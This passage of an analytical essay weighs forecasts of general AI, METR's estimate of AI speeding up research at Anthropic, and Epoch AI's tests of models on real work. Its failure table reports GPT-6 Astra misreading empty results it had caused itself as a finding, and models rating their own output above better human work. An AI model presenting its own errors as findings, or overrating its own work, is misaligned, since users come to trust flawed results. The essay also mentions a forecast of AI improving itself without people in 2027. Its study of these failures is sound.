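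It is less clear how many people could take that last step. One commenter under *Real AGI* expected the cost of power to leave only three or four companies able to build general AI by 2030, with open-source developers far behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a much smaller gap in cybersecurity, where the best model that anyone can download scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. With a gap that short, one company's restraint would not keep an ability scarce for long, although running many copies of a model still takes a lot of computing power.

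### How the 2024 forecasts look now

Herd said in 2024 that five years was "well within" his timeline, which suggests general AI in 2029 or earlier, but added that it could take longer. The objector thought five years was too soon but was not sure. Neither forecast can be judged yet, and both are loose enough to be consistent with general AI arriving in either 2029 or 2031. The objector had also opposed five-year forecasts made after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and those forecasts end in late 2027.

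Whether a forecast of AGI proves right will depend partly on how AGI is defined. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. By that standard, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps that are no longer simple errors. His definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. Herd's definition requires continual learning, which current models still largely lack. Progress since 2024 has been fast enough to make Herd's five-year forecast look reasonable, but it has come mostly from better models, so it doesn't show that he was right about integration.

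After Helm-Burger offered to wager on the dispute, the objector bet "no" in a market that Helm-Burger had created on Manifold, a site where the price of a bet serves as a probability. The question was roughly whether scaffolding and extra computation at run time would be worth as much as training for GPT-5, and "yes" stood at 82%. Betting "no" at that price was worthwhile for anyone who thought "yes" was less than 82% likely, including someone who put it at 70%.

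The objector expected the market to be hard to resolve, because o1 seemed to benefit from both more training and more computation at run time. OpenAI released a GPT-5 in 2025, but its gains were also hard to attribute to one or the other. Developers train such models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that reasoning can become training material for later models, so the two effects can't be cleanly separated. Either outcome would also be weak evidence about joining subsystems, since a model can gain from reasoning longer without being connected to anything new.

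### What faster progress at Anthropic says about integration

It is easier to examine whether AI will shorten each successive integration, because METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

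Researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her simple model treats researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C as equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, and AI help does not make those runs larger. Cotra therefore estimates that discoveries must come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If C grows no faster than before, L has to be four to nine times as large. She suggests that L would now have to be about ten times as large, because the easiest discoveries are made first, but she calls this figure very uncertain.

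Tenfold faster engineering would shorten some joins far more than others. A two-year job with 22 months of engineering and two months of waiting for test results would shrink to 2.2 + 2 = 4.2 months. A job with 12 months of engineering and 12 months of recording robots would still take 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore supports the general-model view where every part is software, but supports it much less for robots.

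METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could soon improve itself without people, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if the finding is right, it applies to research done largely on computers.

The measure also favours tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, followed up with METR's own tests of public models, including tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result. Long projects that draw on many abilities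 are often hard to check, so training may improve models most slowly on the tasks that depend most on integration.

### Which failures are failures to combine abilities

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%.

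Those two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of that index, so a doubling in the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting better at whole jobs twice as fast.

A model can fail at a job because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it at the right moment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give examples from an earlier round, and the November tests add others:

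| What went wrong | Likely kind of failure | Reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its experiment's runs gave no answer, then treated this as a finding about the models | Combining | It had chosen the limit itself, so it already had the explanation | Hong and colleagues |
| Models relied on their first attempts | Combining | They can revise work when someone asks them to | Hong |
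| Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments | Unclear | They may lack practical knowledge or fail to apply it | Hong and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with information despite having many examples of Epoch's style | Mostly a missing ability | It could draw charts, but judged badly what to leave out | Hong and colleagues |
| Models preferred their own output to better human work | Missing ability | Comparing two finished pieces requires judgement, not another part | Hong |
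| Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did | Missing ability | The task is a single judgement | Newsroom America |

The token limit is the clearest case of a failure to combine abilities. To test this, someone could show the model its settings beside the empty results and ask what went wrong. A correct answer would mean that the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it when it interpreted the experiment, while a wrong answer would point to a missing ability.

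The same model set the limit and interpreted the results, so a gap between separately built subsystems can't explain that mistake. Putting everything in one network therefore doesn't guarantee that knowledge from one step will reach the next. A scaffold could add a review before the model reports its findings, but a reviewer that rates its own work above better work will miss many of the faults.

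Epoch's scores also show how steady progress could look like a jump. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, that rises to 14%, at 95% to about 60%, and at 99% to about 90%. Most of the increase in completed tasks comes near the end, even if each requirement improves gradually and nobody adds a new part.

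However, different tasks will reach that point at different times. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. There were no passes partly because Epoch had removed a task that a model could do. The removal also suggests that AI is taking over work one task at a time, at least at Epoch.
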